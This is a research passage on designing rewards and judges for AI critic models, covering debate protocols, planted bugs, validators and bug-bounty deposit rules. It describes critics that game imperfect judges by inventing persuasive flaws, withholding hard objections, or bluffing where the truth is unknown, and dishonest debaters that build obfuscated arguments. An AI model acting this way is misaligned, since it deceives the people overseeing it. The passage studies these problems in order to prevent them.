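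On MATH, the resulting 3B critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the best of the earlier methods that reward only the revision. The actor's accuracy was 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with that earlier method, and 48.6% with the new one. Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered the share of correct verdicts to 77.7%.

These results come from a critic trained with an answer key, which someone reviewing new research wouldn't have. Even so, it missed most errors on hard problems. In a test with a 7B critic on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school math competition, the actor got 6.67% of answers right. A critic trained only to imitate example critiques also judged 6.67% of the answers correctly, the score it would get by approving everything. The Critique-RL critic judged 30.1% correctly. Since about 93% of the answers were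 wrong, it flagged at most about a third of the wrong ones. No judge was rejecting its objections, so it more likely missed errors because it lacked the ability to find them or had trained on easier problems.

### Flaws a model detects but doesn't describe

A critic can also have good reason to think an answer is wrong without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found an early sign of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and write critiques. They then picked the better of two answers to the same question in two ways, using either the model's verdicts or the severity of the flaws its critiques pointed out.

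For text summaries, choosing answers by the models' verdicts worked better than choosing them by the critiques, and larger models didn't close the gap. Verdicts also worked better on a logic task, but critiques worked better on addition and on a reading-comprehension task. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into critiques. They also offer a less worrying explanation for the summaries. A model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often contain mistakes, which would improve its verdict even if it didn't know what the mistake was.

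These models had learned by imitating people, so the gap didn't come from a judge rejecting their objections. Much stronger models showed something similar in the proof-checking test by Kong and colleagues, where they sometimes rejected an invalid proof for reasons that didn't match the experts' annotations. The two tests differ too much to show whether the gap has narrowed.

Such a suspicion is nearly worthless to a critic whose reward depends on a judge. "Something is wrong here" gives the judge nothing to check, so b is close to 1 unless the judge takes the critic's word for it.

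### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest proposer can exploit this. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that such a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably do so could factor the number by repeatedly splitting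 the range.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The debater builds one by repeatedly picking a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these picks, the debater has plenty of false but reasonable-sounding claims to use.

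The honest critic can only object that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest critic can make the same objection to a long, sound argument, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart. Under any policy, the judge upholds the valid objection and the spurious one equally often, so a = 1 − b and J = 0. By the break-even analysis, no reward or penalty can encourage honest objections while discouraging dishonest ones.

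Checking steps at random helps only if the argument has many errors or few steps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, 20 random checks find it 2% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 checks of a failed argument find an error at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that have few steps or can tolerate many errors, and they believe many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

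### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. Their critic, the estimator, doesn't have to point to the false step. The debate works as follows:

1. The proposer, whom they call the prover, claims an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
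2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate repeats with that subclaim until it is small enough for a human to judge.

At each level, the prover gains if it correctly names the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities and loses if it gets the direction wrong. The estimator gains what the prover loses.

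Suppose each claim splits into four parts over five levels, which makes 1,024 small claims, and neither side knows which one of them is false. The estimator can reject the whole argument while giving each of the first four parts a 75% chance of being true, because exactly one of them is false and each is equally likely to be the one. At the bottom level, it gives each small claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If the prover picks a small claim at random and says this estimate is too low, it usually wins 1/1,024 and rarely loses 1,023/1,024, so it averages exactly zero. To do better, the prover would have to know something about where the flaw is.

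The main theorem shows that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's. How much counts as comparable depends on q, the number of subclaims per level, because the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Under this rule, however, an estimator could attack an honest prover's sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

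Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far more fragile. If exactly one step fails, any given step has only a 0.1% chance of being the one that fails, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000.

When the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if it is true. The protocol thus avoids false rejections of valid objections to obfuscated arguments by allowing false acceptances of spurious objections to fragile ones. That tradeoff seems reasonable for empirical science, where several lines of evidence often support a conclusion, but less so for mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the proposer supply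 enough tests that the case doesn't depend on any single one.

The rewards could also be hard to learn from. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, while the last round alone can move the reward by up to 1. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed minimum is 1/4,096. A developer might need a great many debates to distinguish such a small advantage from noise.

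The July 2026 revision corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong. Even with the corrected theorem, the estimator doesn't identify where a paper's flaw is. It may learn to predict only that a paper is probably wrong, which is useful for training a proposer but is a poor review.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol with small Llama models on questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to match the verdicts of a stronger model, which stood in for the human judge, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

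Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because models this small struggled even to break a claim into sensible parts. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they never tried deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the trial didn't test the protocol's main promised benefit.

### Why silence is hard to see

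Reviewers can count bogus reports, but an objection that a critic withholds leaves no record. The usual statistics may even improve when the critic keeps quiet. Suppose a critic finds every flaw in a set of papers containing 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and the judge from the start of this section rules on its objections.

| | Critic reports both kinds | Critic reports only easy flaws |
|---|---|---|
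| Valid objections raised | 200 | 100 |
| Valid objections upheld | 130 | 90 |
| Measured false-rejection rate | 35% | 10% |
| Real flaws withheld or rejected | 70 | 110 |

The judge appears to have improved because the objections it used to get wrong no longer reach it. A designer who recalculates the payoffs from the new figures would conclude that a penalty of up to 9R is safe, although the old figures allowed at most 1.9R. A harsher penalty would make the critic even less likely to start reporting the hard flaws again.

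Developers have designed commercial code reviewers to report less. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI accepts "modestly reduced recall" (recall is the share of real bugs its reviewer reports) in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that programmers will ignore or switch off a noisy tool, so a reviewer that reports everything may not protect anyone.

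They want each comment's expected benefit to exceed its expected cost:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This is the critic's payoff from earlier, where R is the time saved by catching a bug, L is the time wasted by a false alarm and k is the time spent checking. It discourages the critic from reporting flaws that are hard to check, even if the programmer never misjudges a comment. Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 15. If checking takes 5 minutes, a comment is worthwhile when the critic is more than 27% confident in it. If checking takes 40 minutes, the cutoff is 73%. Staying silent below the cutoff may well be the best use of the programmer's time, provided that 60 minutes is a fair estimate of the time saved by catching a subtle bug.

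OpenAI's programmers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure roughly indicates the reviewer's precision, but it doesn't measure what the reviewer left unreported. Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, but only on issues that people had already identified, a limit they acknowledge. Bugs that people find hard to see are likely to be missing from both the reviewer's comments and the recall test.

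GitHub made a similar choice for its Copilot reviewer. In March 2026, its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that the tool makes no comment in 29% of reviews, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". The company tests the tool on known code issues, which can reveal when it misses flaws of those kinds. On real projects, GitHub tracks users' reactions to comments and whether programmers fix the flagged issues, but neither measure detects a flaw that the tool didn't mention.

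Some metrics reward a critic for saying nothing. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a code review bot that gets a perfect precision score on any change where it makes no suggestions. If the bot comments on 10 changes out of 100 and half of its suggestions on each are good, its average precision is 95%. The evaluation also measures recall, which it defines as the bot's share of all the suggestions that programmers adopted, whether from the bot or from people. A bug that everyone misses therefore doesn't lower the bot's recall.

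These companies openly chose precision, and none describes a reviewer that learned to keep quiet about flaws because its judge was unreliable. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance, with automated checks that flag too much. But programmers' reactions also act as a judge's verdicts, and training a reviewer on them would penalise comments that are correct but hard to confirm.

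Bugs that surface later are some evidence of what a reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged code changes now need follow-up fixes, though they give no figures. That is encouraging for ordinary bugs, but the ones hardest to verify may take years to surface.

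## Which rules keep criticism honest when the judge is imperfect?

A bug that surfaces years later comes too late to train a critic. But if a developer knows about some flaws in advance, most easily by planting them, the critic's reward for finding those flaws needn't depend on the judge's opinion.

### Planting flaws

OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that it trained to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To keep the bugs hard to find, the team asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

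The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one from their own bug descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the overall ratings and used its predictions as the critic's reward.

People still rated the critiques, but they already knew about one bug that a good critique should name. That mainly reduces false rejections, because a rater who knows about a bug will rarely dismiss a critique that names it. Raters also agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without the programs that had planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters had made the reward less accurate.

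CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Invented bugs remained a problem. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. To manage this trade-off, OpenAI generated 28 candidate critiques per program and chose the one with the highest score, calculated as its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more bugs and invented more. The team didn't know which bonus size would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts achieved a better balance than any bonus size, since they often deleted its weaker comments.

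In another experiment, the team planted no flaws and ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who had read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Reviewers without critiques rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. Much of the difference probably comes from real problems that the first rater missed. But some of it could be false acceptance, and without known flaws there is no way to tell how much.

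Later projects have taken known truth from experts instead, as Kong and colleagues did with annotated proofs and DeepSeekMath-V2 with scored ones.

### How much known truth is enough?

Suppose the developer knows the truth for a share s of the cases and bases the critic's reward on it. The judge decides the other cases, and the critic can't tell which are which. The judge's errors then affect the reward only in the remaining cases, so the effective error rates fall to

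(1 − s)a and (1 − s)b.

If a critic has become so persuasive that the judge upholds 60% of its invented flaws, and the reward and the penalty are equal (t = 0.5), the critic gains by inventing flaws. It stops gaining once (1 − s) × 60% is below 50%, which happens when s, the share of cases where the truth is known, is above one sixth, or about 17%. In general, s must exceed 1 − t/a, where a is the share of invented flaws the judge upholds. At t = 0.5, knowing the truth in slightly more than half of the cases would be enough even if the judge upheld every invented flaw.

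Knowing the truth in some cases also helps with flaws that are hard to verify. In an earlier example, the judge upheld 60% of polished falsehoods but only 40% of valid objections that were hard to check, so no payoffs could discourage the falsehoods while encouraging the valid objections. The table shows how often each succeeds as the share of cases with known truth rises.

| Share of cases with known truth | Polished falsehood succeeds | Valid but hard to check succeeds | Workable range for t |
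|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | none |
| 10% | 54% | 46% | none |
| 25% | 45% | 55% | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 40% | 36% | 64% | 0.36 to 0.64 |

Correcting the rewards for the judge's average error rates can't achieve this, because the correction leaves polished falsehoods ahead of the harder valid objections.

The 17% is a minimum. Just above it, the extra reward for honesty is so small that it might not affect training. Egashira and colleagues had to use an accurate checker in every second training step, far more than 17%, to prevent collapse.

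The calculation also fails if the critic can recognise the cases where the developer knows the truth. Suppose these make up 20% of all cases and the critic recognises half of them. Among the remaining cases, the developer knows the truth in only 11%, and an invented flaw succeeds 53% of the time. Training would then favour honesty in the cases the critic recognises and bluffing in the rest.

McAleese and colleagues checked for this risk by training models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size, so a strong critic might well learn to tell them apart. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to notice. The researchers suggest, but did not try, training models to insert more natural-looking bugs.

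### Why some of the work must be clean

When a developer plants a bug in a program, they know that an objection to that bug is valid. If the critic objects to a different line, it may have invented a flaw or found a natural one. Leaving these other objections to the judge leaves *a* unchanged, but counting them all as spurious penalises the critic for finding real flaws. Planted flaws therefore lower *b* but do little to lower *a*. Lowering *a* requires work that is known to be sound, where every objection is spurious.

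A critic trained only on flawed work also learns to be too suspicious. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of all programs are flawed, a program with the sign has an 80% chance of being flawed. If only a tenth are flawed, the chance is 31%. A critic trained on the first mix would object to many sound programs in the second. If every training program is flawed, the critic never has a reason to say it found nothing.

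Work known to be sound is harder to obtain than work known to be flawed, because showing that a program is sound means ruling out every bug, while finding one bug shows that it is flawed. A machine-checked proof qualifies as sound, at least for the exact statement it proves. A simulated dataset comes close, since the developer chose the effects in it. A published paper doesn't qualify, and an ordinary answer key may not either, as the faulty BigCodeBench tests showed. CriticGPT's training data included some unaltered programs, but nobody had established that they were free of bugs.

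### Letting the proposer reply

A proposer can answer objections in every case, including those where nobody knows the truth. Its reply may expose a spurious objection, or it may talk the judge out of a valid one. Let x be the share of upheld spurious objections that the reply overturns, and y the share of upheld valid ones. The reply then lowers a by xa and raises b by y(1 − b), so J improves only if

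xa > y(1 − b).

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the reply has to overturn spurious objections more than eight times as readily as valid ones. With a = 60% and b = 40%, it only has to overturn them more readily. Replies should therefore help most when the judge upholds many spurious objections. (This assumes that a reply never persuades the judge to uphold an objection it would have rejected.)

Three teams have tested replies, with results that seem to conflict:

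| Study and task | Judge | Effect of adding a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Reasons at length | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | No private reasoning, under 50 words | More reliable judge, more accurate proposer |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming and logic puzzles | Gives a verdict without reasoning | More accurate proposer |
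| Arcadia Alignment, formal proofs | Gives a verdict without reasoning | Less accurate proposer |
| Elasky and colleagues, programming and logic puzzles | Reasons at length | Same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases where a critic had helped |

The judge's ability explains much of the pattern. Kenton and colleagues used a weakened judge that was easy to bluff, so there were many spurious objections for a reply to correct. With a reply, the proposer trained against this judge became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply. The replies weren't good examples of honest argument, since the proposer learned to use bold text and capitals and to make accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics with the replies than without them.

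The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested had no training in winning debates and seldom attacked correct answers, so replies had little to correct. Hearing the full exchange, rather than only the critic's opening, led the two weakest judges to do more checking of their own. The share of their correct verdicts that involved some checking rose from 16% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 25% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. The extra checking didn't improve their verdicts. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts and caution that replies might still be useful in training.

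Arcadia Alignment used a judge that couldn't reason before deciding, which makes it similar to the weakened judge, and replies helped in the same way on programming and logic puzzles. Debate also beat a proposer given the same amount of extra text to think in, so the gains didn't come only from having more text.

On proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, replies made the proposer win more often but be right less often. The judge apparently accepted defences of broken proofs, so y was high. The same could happen with other arguments that are too intricate for the judge to follow, although anyone assessing a real Lean proof would run the proof checker. Giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate on these tasks. A random selection of 30 questions showed broadly the same trends as the 28 in the main experiments.

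The order of turns matters too. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment, the proposer had the last word. In Wells and colleagues' longer game, the critic could "back-stab" only because it spoke last. A rule against new objections in the final turn would prevent this.

### Demanding evidence

A judge that is easily persuaded can still test a claim by running a program, so many bug bounties ask for a reproducer, which is an input or script that triggers the bug. In April 2026, Google changed its Android and Chrome reward programmes to favour reports that contain little besides a reproducer. SecurityWeek quotes the company as wanting "concrete proof that a bug exists", since AI has made long write-ups effortless.

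Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that bogus AI reports can't contain a good reproducer, but Turso's experience with deliberately corrupted database files shows that such reports can still include a misleading one. Running a reproducer can confirm what a program does, but a judge still has to decide whether that behaviour is a flaw.

Andrew also accepts that the requirement may exclude some kinds of vulnerability, but thinks these are typically less important. That may be true of software bounties, but it is a poor assumption for research. A biased choice of patients can invalidate a medical trial, and no script will reproduce that flaw. If a judge upheld 40% of valid objections of this kind before the rule, it will uphold none afterwards, so *b* for those flaws will rise from 60% to 100%.

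Code4rena ran contests to find flaws in smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain). Under its *Submission guidelines*, some contests treated a report as insufficient unless it included a demonstration that ran in the supplied test suite. Researchers could skip the demonstration if at least 40% of their past reports of serious flaws had been valid, so they could still report a real flaw that was hard to demonstrate.

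In training, a developer can go further and let an outside check set the reward. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote short biographies and another, the critic, named a single claim that was probably wrong. A validator compared that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim was wrong, the critic earned 1 and the writer 0, and if it was right, the rewards were reversed. For programs, the critic proposed a test case instead of a claim.

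The validator doesn't read arguments, so the critic gains nothing by writing persuasively. With an 8-billion-parameter model and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Instead checking every fact during training produced 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

Wu and colleagues also varied the validator and the critic, using a smaller model:

| Training arrangement | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
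|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Accurate validator, fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Accurate validator, trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Random verdicts have a J of zero, and training on them achieved nothing, as the break-even analysis predicts. With the fixed critic, a slightly larger share of the writer's facts were correct, but only because the writer learned to include fewer facts. On programming tasks, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

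Even late in the biography training, around 60% of the facts the critic challenged were correct. It had to challenge something every time and had no penalty for being wrong. These mistaken challenges do little harm when a validator filters every objection before anyone acts on it, but the critic's unfiltered output would make a poor review. The validator also can't reward an objection it can't check, such as the claim that a biography is accurate but misleading because of what it omits.

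### Paying for concessions and charging for errors

The remaining remedies change the payoffs instead of the judge's errors. One is to pay the critic for conceding that work is sound. If a concession always earns v, objecting has to earn more than v to be worthwhile, and the break-even probability becomes

t = (v + L + k)/(R + L).

With no penalty and no fee, a reward of R/2 for conceding sets t at 0.5. This is convenient if rewards can't go below zero, but it also rewards critics that don't inspect the work. Suppose 20% of the work is flawed, inspecting always reveals any flaw but takes effort equivalent to losing 0.05R, and the judge upholds 80% of valid objections. Without a reward for conceding, inspecting nets 0.11R more than doing nothing. With that reward, inspecting nets 0.51R and conceding everything without inspecting nets 0.50R, so inspecting gains the critic only 0.01R.

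Planting flaws can restore the critic's incentive to inspect. If the developer knows the truth in a quarter of these cases and deducts 2R whenever the critic concedes work with a known flaw, the critic again earns 0.12R more by inspecting than by conceding everything. Kenton and colleagues' unsuccessful runs with draws included no such check, though nobody knows whether a lack of inspection caused the failure.

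Penalising every rejected objection discourages valid objections that are hard to prove. The developer can instead let the judge leave objections unresolved, and penalise only those the judge shows to be false. The table compares these rules using made-up verdict rates and a penalty equal to R.

| Objection | Upheld | Unresolved | Shown false | Penalty if not upheld | Penalty only if shown false | The same, plus a fee of 0.15R |
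|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hard to verify | 40% | 55% | 5% | −0.20R | +0.35R | +0.20R |
| Invented, specific | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.80R | −0.50R | −0.65R |
| Invented, too vague to refute | 10% | 90% | 0% | −0.80R | +0.10R | −0.05R |

Penalising only proven errors makes the valid objection worth raising, but it also rewards vague ones. In this example, deducting a small amount of reward for every objection solves that. The deduction must be larger than the reward for a vague objection but smaller than the reward for a valid one, so the developer needs to measure both.

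### Deposits and limits in audit contests

Smart-contract platforms have used such payments with people. Code4rena's *Bounties* set a deposit of 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency) for every bounty report. Researchers got it back if the report was valid or if the project labelled it "wontfix", which usually means the project accepts the behaviour as described but won't change it. They lost it if the report was invalid or spam.

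In the earlier example, where a report cost 50 cents and the bounty was $1,000, a guess was worth filing if it had better than a one-in-1,600 chance of being right. A $25 deposit raises that threshold to one in 32. With a $50,000 bounty, however, the same deposit sets the threshold at only about one in 1,570. To make researchers wait until they are 50% sure, the deposit for the $1,000 bounty would have to be about $666. Small fixed deposits can therefore discourage careless mass submissions, but not informed gambles on large rewards.

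Deposits also make false rejections more costly to honest researchers. At Code4rena, the team offering the bounty normally judged the reports, so it saved money by rejecting them. Researchers could appeal, and Code4rena would appoint other judges if the team agreed. Letting the critic appeal reduces false rejections, much as letting the proposer reply reduces false acceptances.

Sherlock, another contest platform, dropped its fines for invalid reports and used researchers' records instead. It withheld all payments until a researcher had submitted at least two valid issues and at least 20% of their reports had been valid, counting contests since July 2023. Sherlock was receiving hundreds of invalid reports in every contest and wanted to spend less on reviewing them. It required two valid issues to stop people from opening many accounts and filing one guess from each.

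The 20% rule affects researchers differently depending on their past success. A researcher right at the limit can't file many reports with less than a 20% chance of being valid without losing payments. One with 50 valid reports out of 100 can file another 150 invalid ones before payments stop.

Code4rena limited the number of reports directly. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* define a researcher's "signal" as the share of their reports of high- and medium-risk flaws that proved valid, and set these limits:

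| Past valid share | Reports allowed per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20%, or too few reports to tell | 1 | 2 |
| 20% to just under 40% | 2 | 10 |
| 40% or more | 10 | unlimited |

Limiting how many reports each researcher can file prevents floods without charging anyone, and opening a new account allows only one or two more reports. But a researcher who can file only one report will choose the flaw that the judge is most likely to uphold, and a rejection lowers their future limit. Both effects discourage researchers from reporting flaws that are hard to verify. Code4rena also used the same measure to limit how many comments people could file disputing a judge's decisions, so those with the most past rejections had the fewest chances to contest new ones.

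Sherlock also reduced the reward for duplicates. If n people reported the same medium-severity flaw, each earned 0.9ⁿ⁻¹/n points, so a unique finding earned 1 point and a finding reported by ten people earned each of them about 0.04. This favours looking where others don't, which could be useful when many critics run on the same model. But the formula doesn't fully prevent people from filing the same finding twice. If one other person has reported the flaw, filing from one account earns 0.45 points and filing from two earns 0.54 in total.

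These rules are now mostly out of use. ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown* (2026) reports that Code4rena announced its shutdown on May 13, 2026, and AMBCrypto (2026) reports that the bounty platform Immunefi is taking on Code4rena's customers. Sherlock has since labelled its contest documentation deprecated. Neither platform's rules include figures on how the deposits, fines or limits changed submissions, so they serve more as examples of design than as evidence that the designs worked.

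Sherlock's replacement, Audit Engine, combines AI tools and human researchers and uses an AI system to judge their findings. *Why We Built Sherlock Audit Engine* describes a category called "Invalid but Interesting" for useful analysis that falls short of a proven flaw. This resembles the unresolved verdict above, although the company doesn't explain whether it rewards such findings. Sherlock also measures each participant's precision and coverage. Coverage is the share of all validated findings that the participant discovered. It excludes real flaws that the judging system rejects, so it can't reveal false rejections.

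### Measuring the judge and setting the payoffs

Every remedy depends on error rates that a developer can't know without measuring them. Elasky and colleagues suggest two checks before using a critic at all: whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verifies its claims. The following procedure adds the payoffs and the effects of training:

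1. Collect test cases with known truth. Include planted flaws that are easy to verify, planted flaws that are hard to verify and work that is known to be sound. Keep these cases out of training.
2. Train the critic briefly under provisional payoffs, then collect its objections. An untrained critic's objections would make the judge look too reliable.
3. Sort the objections by type of flaw and style of argument, and measure how often the judge upholds each kind. For spurious objections this rate is a, and for valid ones it is 1 − b.
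4. Compare the kind of spurious objection that the judge upholds most often with the kind of valid objection that it upholds least often. A workable t must lie between those two rates. If the spurious rate is higher, change the rules or improve the judge before training further.
5. Choose t, and set the penalty to L = (tR − k − v)/(1 − t), where v is zero if conceding earns nothing.
6. Repeat the measurements as training proceeds, and adjust the payoffs or stop.

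Measuring the judge's error rates takes a fair number of cases. If the judge upholds 10 of 100 spurious objections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. If it upholds 40 of 400, the range narrows to between 7% and 13%. Each kind of objection needs its own sample. A workable range for t that is only a few points wide could easily be the result of sampling error.

Suppose step 3 shows, as in the earlier example, that the judge upholds 60% of polished falsehoods and 40% of valid objections that are hard to check. No value of t works with these rates. The developer therefore adds known truth to a quarter of the training cases, which lowers the share of these falsehoods upheld to 45% and raises the share of these valid objections upheld to 55%. The developer then sets t to 0.5, with equal reward and penalty.

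After more training, the critic has become more persuasive, and the judge now upholds 75% of its false objections. When the truth is known in a quarter of cases, these false objections succeed 56% of the time, slightly more often than valid ones. Raising the known share to 35% lowers the success rate of false objections to 49% and raises that of valid ones to 61%. The developer can then set t to 0.55, which requires a penalty of about 1.22R.

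The reward alone doesn't show how the critic's behavior has changed, so the developer can use the test cases to track how often it reports each kind of planted flaw and how often it attacks sound work. Fewer reports of the harder flaws suggest that the penalty is too high or that the critic has stopped looking for them. More attacks on sound work suggest that the penalty is too low or that the judge has become easier to fool. If both happen at once, changing the penalty will make one of them worse, so the developer needs a better judge or more cases where the truth is known.
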